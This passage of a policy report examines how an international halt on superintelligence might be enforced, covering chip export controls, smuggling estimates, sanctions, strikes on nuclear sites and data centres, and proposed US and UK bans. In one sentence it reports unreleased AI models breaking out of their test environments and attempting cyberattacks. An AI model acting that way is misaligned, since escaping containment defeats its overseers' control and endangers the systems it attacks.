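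The United States tightened its controls again in November 2026, requiring a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The new rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials feared that traders there would pass chips on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rental threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s. The rule seriously hinders frontier training but hardly affects smaller projects. A Chinese company renting just under the threshold could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's treaty in about 15 days, but would need 21 years to match the training compute of Grok 4.

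### What the controls slowed

China has far fewer chips than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about 7 to 1. AI Frontiers puts the ratio between 9 and 12 to 1.

The controls on equipment and memory probably explain much of why China has trouble making up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

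The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. Others measure the gap in percentages on various tests. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. But Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months as the controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

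If compute alone determined ability, one would expect a larger gap between American and Chinese models. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would be about 17 months behind (ln(10)/ln(5) ≈ 1.4 years). Chinese companies are closer than that partly because they can learn from American methods and train on the outputs of American models.

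Nobody can observe how far China would have got without the controls. American companies also have more money: China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But money no longer seems to be the main constraint. In *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), Yang, a journalist at The Information, says that DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's best-known AI companies, now have more money than they can find compute to spend it on.

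Export controls have probably slowed China's largest projects by some months. A seven-month lead is valuable in a race, but it would not protect a halt for long if China refused to join. To hold China below a fixed level, the controls would have to nearly stop its progress, which they have not come close to doing.

### Smuggled and rented chips

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) quotes both statements.

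The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the data were patchy. Epoch AI later estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. Evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains gave a median of 530,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, and evidence of chips reaching buyers gave 700,000. Combining the two gave 660,000. The median for 2025 alone was 480,000, three times that for 2024.

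Most of the uncertainty comes from undiscovered cases. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, which Epoch AI assumes is between 10% and 80% of the total. The allegations may also be false. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers. In another, Nvidia audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that had imported at least 136,000 of its chips, and could not find about 50,000. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the missing chips.

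Trade statistics also suggest that restricted chips are reaching China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, almost one and a half times the power of the largest AI data centre in the world. It also finds that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. This is weaker evidence, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was sent, and many of the servers contain no AI chips.

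Chinese companies could also use chips legally by renting them from other owners. Megaspeed, for example, rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the compute available to Chinese companies. The rules already covered sales to these companies' foreign subsidiaries, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains, but not rentals. The November rule was meant to close this gap, but according to Nanos and his co-authors, a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

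Smuggling on this scale is still too small for China to match the United States, which would take millions of chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A country trying to break a halt needs far fewer, because everyone else has stopped. Plan A's secret Chinese project has 500,000 H100s, less than the median estimate of what smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025.

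Fewer chips might leak under a halt that China joined than have leaked over the last four years, because trading in restricted chips is currently legal in China. Dealers there advertise them openly, and the police have no reason to interfere. Under a treaty that China supported, the same dealers would be breaking Chinese law. If China refused to join, the last four years would be a fair guide to what its companies could get.

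### What the controls spurred

China's government has responded by putting pressure on American industry. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, magnets and electronics, and in October 2025 its government announced severe limits on exporting them. The United States had just extended its own restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. On 30 October the two governments suspended both measures, a "freeze-for-freeze" that TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) describes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put the American suspension into effect. Critical minerals were still to be negotiated after the May 2026 summit, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026).

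The episode is probably the clearest evidence that a country under economic pressure can also apply it. Although China could not make the chips it wanted, it forced the United States to give up a new restriction within weeks.

Beijing has also used the controls as a reason to push companies towards Chinese chips. Its internet regulator told them again in September 2025 not to buy from Nvidia (ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*). They had bought almost $18 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips before Washington halted sales. When Washington allowed sales again, China restricted imports. This left Chinese developers with less computing power in the short run, but it gave Huawei customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia. Their business should help Huawei pay for better chips and software.

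Chinese companies have also concentrated on getting more out of each chip. They would have wanted efficient methods anyway, but having few chips gives them a stronger reason to look for them. In a long halt, better training methods could matter more than Huawei's chip output, because a coalition cannot undo their discovery.

### Threatening trade to win a slowdown

Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein would instead use economic pressure to back an agreement that slows AI development in both the United States and China. They expect China to refuse permanent second place, so they want the United States to offer the agreement and be ready to throttle trade if China turns it down. They wrote in October 2026, after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development and after unreleased models had broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

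Gan's model gives some idea of how large a trade penalty would have to be to deter cheating. In its prisoner's dilemma, a country gains 0.7 units of payoff by cheating successfully, so if cheating is always punished, the penalty only needs to exceed 0.7. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, it must exceed 1.4.

A government too afraid of an AI race to restart one could still credibly threaten to stop trading goods as a penalty.

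China has reason to take such a threat seriously. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to disruptions in semiconductor supply. But a threat can only win a concession if the target believes the pressure will end once it complies. Neither Biden nor Trump imposed the chip controls to get a mutual pause, so Chinese leaders may well suspect that the United States would keep the controls even after China agreed to one.

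Critics also expect pressure to hasten China's independence from foreign suppliers. Quartz reported during the 2025 trade truce that Beijing was already answering American controls with self-reliance and retaliation. Suppose a cut-off would at first cost China four times as much as deterrence requires. If self-reliance reduces that cost by 15% a year, the threat remains strong enough to deter for eight and a half years. At 30% a year, it lasts less than four. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why throttling is better suited to getting an agreement signed than to enforcing it for decades.

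*Trump Should Judge Every Deal With China by One Question*, published by the American think tank ITIF before Goldstein and Salib's proposal, objects to treating technology restrictions as ordinary bargaining chips. ITIF fears that Washington would trade a lasting advantage for a short-term gain. Goldstein and Salib could answer that a verified slowdown is worth far more than the soybean purchases and tariff cuts in a normal trade deal, but that assumes verification works.

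### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known count of economic sanctions is in the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. They examined 115 cases since 1914 and classed 40 of them, about a third, as successes. They scored each case from one to four for how far the target met the demands, and from one to four for how much the sanctions had contributed. A case counted as a success if the product of the two scores was at least nine.

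Robert Pape reviewed the same 40 cases in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five as successes, or 4% of the original 115. He argued that force had settled 18 of the others, that the target had never made the concession in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were too unclear to judge. Elliott replied that Pape gave sanctions no credit when they had worked alongside other kinds of pressure.

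Which count to use depends on whether the plan includes the threat of force. Scher and colleagues would back sanctions with the threat of military strikes, so it would hardly matter to them whether the sanctions or the threat made a government give in. Pape's figure is more relevant to a coalition that has ruled out force.

Both counts leave out sanctions that a government threatened but never had to impose. Daniel Drezner has argued that threatened sanctions succeed more often than imposed ones, because a target that means to concede will usually do so before it suffers the damage. This favors Goldstein and Salib's proposal, which is a threat, but it also suggests that carrying out the threat would be less likely to work, since the governments still refusing would be the ones most willing to endure the damage.

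Sanctions also succeed less often when they demand more. The 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* found success in about half of the cases with modest aims, but in no more than about three in ten with ambitious ones. A demand to give up superintelligence would be among the most ambitious any government has made. Successful sanctions tended to work within a few years, while failed ones lasted much longer. Even the higher success rate is probably too optimistic here, because a case can count as a success once the target concedes, whereas a halt would require it to keep complying for decades.

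### Cutting off the money

Frontier AI looks vulnerable to financial pressure because so few companies pay for it. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected this to rise by 75% in 2026, to over $700 billion. Private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion, according to Stanford's index. Governments that wanted to stop this spending would have to regulate a handful of companies, their lenders and the stock markets that supply much of the capital.

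Lenders can react quickly. Within about two weeks of the November rule, banks had put loans for some Southeast Asian data centres on hold, and operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, according to press reports that Nanos and his co-authors cite. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) estimates that companies had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business. The rule had made it doubtful whether these projects would get the licences they needed, though it had not banned them.

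Restricting funding is a weak way to control a determined state, though. The 100,000 H100s used to train Grok 4 would have cost $3.4 billion at their launch price, about half a percent of what the five companies were expected to invest in 2026. Buildings, power and staff would add to that, but a large state could pay for all of it out of taxes, without needing foreign investors or customers. China also has wealthy companies that can finance computing abroad. Alibaba reportedly lent money to Megaspeed and took its Malaysian business as collateral.

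Financial limits could do a lot to stop private companies in countries that support a halt, and might stop a poor country from starting a project. They would do much less to stop China, whose leading developers can already afford more chips than they can get.

### What the sellers want

The American controls have lasted more than four years under two presidents, but several parts of them have not.

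| Restriction | Introduced | What happened | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of Nvidia's newest chips to China | October 2022 | Still in force | More than 4 years |
| Presumption against selling H200-class chips | October 2022 | Case-by-case review from January 2026 | 39 months |
| AI diffusion rule | January 2025 | Dropped before it took effect | 4 months |
| Halt on H20 sales | April 2025 | Reversed | 3 months |
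| Extension to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | September 2025 | Suspended in a trade deal | 6 weeks |

Commercial interests had a part in all four retreats. Nvidia had long lobbied to sell more chips to China, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Jensen Huang Really Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips*, accuses it of treating its own government as an adversary. The revenue shares also gave the government a financial reason to grant exceptions, although the sums are small for the Treasury. A 25% share of Nvidia's $2.4 billion quarter would be $600 million.

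Commercial interests can also favor tighter controls when the politics change. In November Huang resigned after revelations about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Nvidia then promised to make companies that rent out its chips verify who their users are and where they are, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reports that a bill on remote access had already passed the House of Representatives. If enacted, the bill would be harder to undo than a Commerce Department rule, which the next administration can replace.

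Some proposals for a steadier policy compromise with chip sellers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would allow exports whenever American computing power is at least ten times China's. AI Frontiers suggests a ratio of 8 or 9 to 1. Either rule would preserve the American lead and let Nvidia keep some Chinese business, but neither would limit China's total computing power. If both countries' totals grow 2.6-fold a year, as the world total recently did, a country with a tenth of America's computing power would reach America's current level in about 2.4 years (ln(10)/ln(2.6)).

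A halt would greatly increase the commercial pressure to loosen the controls. Nvidia currently loses little by not selling to China, because memory is scarce and American companies will buy nearly every chip it can make. If a halt ended most of that demand, Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers would have spare capacity, and any country outside the agreement would be one of their few remaining customers for large clusters. Their governments would have to give up tax revenue and jobs every year to keep the controls in place, while the halt kept the danger from becoming visible. A coalition could reduce the pressure by paying the manufacturers to produce less, but it would have to keep paying for as long as the halt lasted.

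## Whether military force ends a programme or delays it

If a state can get enough chips despite export controls and can withstand sanctions, the governments enforcing a halt have only force left. No state is known to have attacked another to stop it from building superintelligence. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, where the attackers also wanted to keep a hostile government from completing a dangerous technology.

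### Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel's government feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor. It began working on uranium enrichment in secret instead, and by 1991 it was close to being able to make a bomb.

Historians disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), argues that Iraq had no real weapons programme before the attack. Some scientists were interested, but they lacked clear orders and enough money, and the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium under inspection. Saddam Hussein committed to a secret programme only after the attack. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said that the staff then grew from 400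 to 7,000, though much of his account of the programme is disputed.

Defenders of the attack think Saddam wanted a bomb anyway and would have got one sooner with a reactor. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that enrichment was the harder and slower route. The attack may therefore have pushed back the earliest date Iraq could have had a bomb, while making Saddam much more determined to get one.

The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Bombing alone would have missed most of it. American planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the air campaign began, and inspectors later found more than twenty sites.

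Syria is the clearest case of military force ending a programme. On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the eastern desert that, according to American officials, was a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, later judged that it was very likely a reactor. Syria denied this, cleared the rubble and put up another building on the site. There is no public evidence that Syria tried to build a second reactor.

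Syria had one reactor and depended on foreigners to build it, so it could not easily start again after Israel's attack. Israel also said nothing publicly about the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president not to retaliate. But the civil war that broke out in 2011 might have stopped the programme anyway.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Centrifuges enrich uranium for use in reactors or bombs, and Iran had to replace about 1,000 of them. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. American officials told the *New York Times* that the sabotage had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, but Ivanka Barzashka found in a 2013 article that it had at most temporarily slowed the programme's growth.

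Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed by 2013, far more than before the Stuxnet attack. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it removed about two-thirds of them and gave up 98% of its enriched uranium. The deal removed many more centrifuges than Stuxnet had, but the reduction lasted only until the deal broke down.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. President Trump said the attacks had obliterated the programme, but according to an early American intelligence report, they had set it back only a few months (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025).

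Later estimates of the delay were somewhat longer. According to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, American intelligence agencies estimated before the attacks that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards that it would need nine months to a year. The attacks therefore added about six months, based on the midpoint of each range.

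The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. After two months of war, the estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb, once it decided to, was still nine months to a year. Most of the new attacks were on conventional military targets. Some analysts also think that few important nuclear targets were left that were easy and safe to destroy. The unchanged estimate also suggests that Iran had rebuilt little in the ten months since the first attacks. The attackers may keep the six months they gained for as long as Iran rebuilds little.

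The strikes on Iran also left inspectors knowing less about its uranium. In June 2025 Iran had about 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% typical of weapons, and the IAEA had verified 432.9 kg of it. With further enrichment, that is enough for about ten bombs. The IAEA says in its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that it can no longer provide any information on the stockpile's size or whereabouts.

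The IAEA had planned to inspect a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. It still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors in July 2025, agreed to a new procedure in September and cancelled it in November. In the latest quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

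In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA called the lack of information "a matter of serious proliferation concern", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran replies that the attacks and continuing threats make normal inspections impossible. That explains only part of the lack of information, because Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, before the attacks.

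Iran may also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the legal basis for the inspections. John (2026) reports in *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* that lawmakers were trying to speed up a bill to do so in September. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, considers a tunnel complex called Pickaxe Mountain a possible site for rebuilding the centrifuge programme.

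A coalition that bombed a suspected AI project could lose its inspectors in the same way. It would then have only satellites and spies to look for the next project.

### What the cases have in common

In 2006, Dan Reiter reviewed the history of preventive attacks on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes and concluded that they are generally ineffective and costly, and can be counterproductive. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks on nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000 and found that states were more likely to attack, or to consider it, if they had recently fought the target. The record therefore consists largely of attacks on bitter enemies, which are also the states most likely to restart their programmes.

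There are too few cases to calculate a reliable success rate, but they suggest that an attack delays a programme for longer when the country can't rebuild it without foreign help. Most countries would resemble Syria in this respect, because they import all their AI chips. China makes some of its own, so it is more like Iran, which can make centrifuges.

### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026 Iran attacked commercial data centres in the Gulf. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, says this was probably the first deliberate air attack on data centres. Amazon Web Services (AWS) said that drones directly hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The Iranian news agency Fars said that Iran had chosen the Bahrain site because of its possible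 role in American military operations. Whether the attack affected any military computing is unknown.

Banks, payment services and delivery apps stopped working. EnterpriseAM, a news service that had to move its own website, reported that many were back within days because they moved to AWS sites in Europe, the United States or Asia. But Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that the whole Bahrain region was still effectively offline in September, more than six months after the strikes. AWS had also given up on recovering data stored only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. It was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for reopening.

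AWS spreads its services across separate zones so that one accident cannot stop them all. The damage in Bahrain affected more than one zone and exceeded what this system could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

These attacks show that a state with a modest air force can put a large commercial site out of action for months. They are weaker evidence about frontier training, which would be harder to move after an attack. A delivery app can move to another continent in a day because it needs few computers, whereas a training run needs tens of thousands of chips close together, and hardly any company has that many idle.

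A developer can still save its progress and keep copies elsewhere. Suppose an attack destroys a site with 100,000 chips three months into a four-month training run. If the developer has a saved copy and another site with 50,000 chips, the last month of work takes two months, so the attack delays the run by one month. Without a second site, the delay lasts as long as it takes to get and install new chips. If smugglers matched Epoch AI's median estimate of their pace in China in 2025, they could replace 100,000 chips in two and a half months.

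An attack on data centres delays a programme much longer if export controls already work well. Attacking the chip factories would delay it even longer, since they take years to replace. But destroying the factories in Taiwan would also hurt countries that had complied with the halt.

### AI sites and enrichment plants

| | Uranium enrichment | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Size and visibility | A plant for a weapons programme can fit inside a mountain and needs little electricity | Training takes a huge site that can use as much power as a city |
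| What an attack may miss | A stockpile of uranium, which a state can hide but not copy | Software and model weights, which a state can copy to any number of places |
| Rebuilding | A state with enough experience can make its own centrifuges | Most states have to import chips, but can install them quickly |
| Staff | Usually work for one national organisation | Work for many companies and universities, in several countries |

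The first phase of Stargate UAE, an AI campus in Abu Dhabi, should use 200 megawatts and perhaps 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to TechSpot. The whole campus would cover 10 square miles, and Iran evidently found it easily. The Next Web (2026) reported that in an April 2026 video, which included night-time footage of the site, a senior officer in Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened to destroy it.

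Developers who expect attacks may build less visible sites. The Emirates are considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Building underground is harder for AI than for centrifuges because the chips give off so much heat. But Iran moved its most sensitive nuclear work underground despite the expense, and a government that thought superintelligence would decide its future might do the same.

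AI developers' biggest advantage over an attacker is that they can copy their models. If Iran loses its 440.9 kg of enriched uranium, it needs working centrifuges and a lot of time to make more. A developer can keep a hundred copies of a terabyte of model weights, and any copy that survives an attack can replace the rest. But the weights are of limited use without chips to run them.

Rebuilding could be quick for a state that has chips in reserve. xAI says it took 122 days to get its first 100,000 H100s running in Memphis, starting with an existing factory building. A state that has lost its only chips might need many years.

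Israel has also killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Reuters that "know-how certainly can be destroyed". He thinks the killings have made it less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. AI researchers are more spread out than Iran's nuclear scientists, and they have published thousands of their methods. AI models can also do a growing share of the research, so part of the know-how is in files that anyone with access can copy. The laws of war also prohibit deliberate attacks on civilian researchers who are not taking part in the fighting.

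### Force against a nuclear power

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and sounded out the Soviet Union about it. It decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor but feared a war that would devastate Seoul. Instead, Washington and Pyongyang negotiated a freeze that kept the reactor shut for eight years. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

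Neither target had a proven nuclear weapon at the time. An attack on AI sites in the United States, China or Russia would be more dangerous, because their leaders could respond by destroying the attacker's cities.

A nuclear-armed state would not automatically answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable Russian bombers in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A single covert attack on a data centre might not lead to war. But stopping a large country's AI programme would probably mean hitting many sites far inland, and aircraft might first have to get past its air defences. Caitlin Talmadge argued in 2017 that a conventional American campaign against China could look like an attempt to disarm it, since it would also threaten parts of China's nuclear forces. Chinese leaders might then consider using their nuclear weapons before they lost them.

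An attacker can also strike a weak state again, as Israel and the United States did in Iran after eight months. An attacker that had narrowly avoided nuclear war would have much more reason to stop after the first attempt, even if the project had survived.

Force therefore works best against the countries least likely to build superintelligence. It could help an American-Chinese coalition stop a smaller state, but it could hardly make the United States or China comply.

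### What the law allows

The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state (Article 2(4)), with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force to maintain or restore peace, and a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs" until the Council has acted.

Many lawyers and governments think a state may also strike first when an attack is clearly about to happen. They usually cite an 1841 letter by the American diplomat Daniel Webster, under which the need for self-defence must be so urgent that it leaves no time to deliberate. Few accept a right to attack because a danger might arise years later. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the Osirak attack as a clear violation of the Charter.

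A training run is not an armed attack, but a government that expected it to lead to a superintelligence capable of killing everyone could argue that waiting for clearer evidence would leave it too late to act. This is a serious argument, but governments have used similar ones to justify ordinary preventive wars, and a rule that accepted it would let any sufficiently frightened state attack. A cyberattack that destroyed equipment would probably count as a use of force too. The *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, classed Stuxnet as one.

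Security Council authorisation would be the safest legal basis for using force. The Council could authorise force against North Korea if all five permanent members agreed, but not against the United States, China or Russia, each of which could veto it. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would let members use force without waiting for the Council. On some readings of the law, members could consent to the use of force against one another, but they could not waive the rights of a country that had refused to join. The UN Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

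Illegality has not prevented such attacks, but it makes them harder to repeat, because allies may refuse to let the attackers use their bases and airspace, and neutral states may sympathise with the target.

### Keeping it up for decades

If each attack sets a determined state back six months, as the 2025 attacks on Iran apparently did, delaying it by 30 years takes 60 attacks. At two years per attack, it takes 15. If the target has nuclear weapons and each attack carries a 2% risk of nuclear war (an invented figure), the risk over 15 attacks is about 26%.

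The longest successful example is Iraq after 1991. American and British aircraft patrolled large parts of the country for twelve years, while inspectors dismantled the weapons programmes and sanctions kept Iraq poor. The American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion found that the nuclear programme ended in 1991 and never restarted. Force can therefore help to stop a weak state from rebuilding its weapons programmes for more than a decade if inspectors are also at work. But the inspectors were absent from late 1998 to late 2002, and without reliable information the American and British governments wrongly convinced themselves that Iraq had resumed its weapons work and invaded to stop it.

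The war with Iran shows how quickly the damage from using force can grow. Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and caused a global energy crisis. The fighting paused after less than six weeks. By November, the results of the American midterm elections seemed to have made another full-scale attack less likely for the time being, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

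Attacks on AI would also become harder as better methods reduced the number of chips a dangerous project needed. An air force can easily destroy a single cabinet of chips, but intelligence services would first have to find it.

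## Whether national bans would survive companies and elections

Every kind of halt needs domestic law to bind the companies that develop advanced AI. That law would have to survive lobbying and changes of government for as long as the halt lasted. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain introduced bills to ban superintelligence in September 2026, but neither has become law.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

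Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the ban covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause covers work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a fiftieth of the number xAI used for Grok 4. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.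 Companies would then need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their plans, Sanders and Casar propose prison sentences of up to 20 years for people who break the law. They compare this to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what they call the "corporate death penalty".

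The condition for ending the pause concerns the department rather than the safety of AI. A president could therefore shorten the pause by appointing officials to write lenient rules within months, or prolong it by leaving posts vacant for years.

Another clause would go further than the pause by banning anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include hacking into computers, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people and modifying the system's own functions. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said today's models can already hack computers and automate research. The article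 concludes that the bill would outlaw the models that frontier laboratories develop today.

That is a hostile reading, but it follows from the sponsors' own words. If courts accepted it, the temporary pause would effectively be permanent for models like today's. Casar seems to want something milder, since he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

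The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Casar wants the next Congress to pass a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. He posted "Ban RSI" the day after METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A narrower bill would probably be easier to pass, but it would prohibit some of the work that companies value most.

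### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI, the non-profit behind *A Narrow Path*, drafted it. More than 70 MPs and peers from several parties, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

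ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by the threat it poses to the state. The ban would cover any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft sets no fixed compute limit. Ministers would monitor companies that supply large amounts of computing power and set precautions that developers must take to avoid improving dangerous AI skills such as hacking and manipulation. Ministers would have to review the reasoning behind these precautions at least every six months.

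The maximum penalty for an individual would be life in prison. A company could pay up to 10% of its worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever is greater, and a court would confiscate its models and hardware. The law would bind the government too, so the army could not run its own project.

The draft also prohibits AI research by AI systems that act with "material autonomy". A system has this autonomy only if no person has specified or approved its objectives or methods before each main stage of the work. A laboratory might therefore avoid the ban by employing someone to approve each stage after a quick look. The draft's rules on dangerous skills disregard "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but its rules on automated research don't repeat those words.

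Under the draft, an activity counts as British if a substantial part of it takes place in Britain, so researchers in London could not avoid the law by using computers in America. They could avoid it by moving to California, because work done wholly outside Britain would remain legal.

The government does not support the bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was leaving room for narrower measures against threats to national security, and *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that it was struggling to agree on how far any rules should go. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack the government's support (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, has also called for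 a broader law and a single AI regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). But Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### Defining what the law forbids

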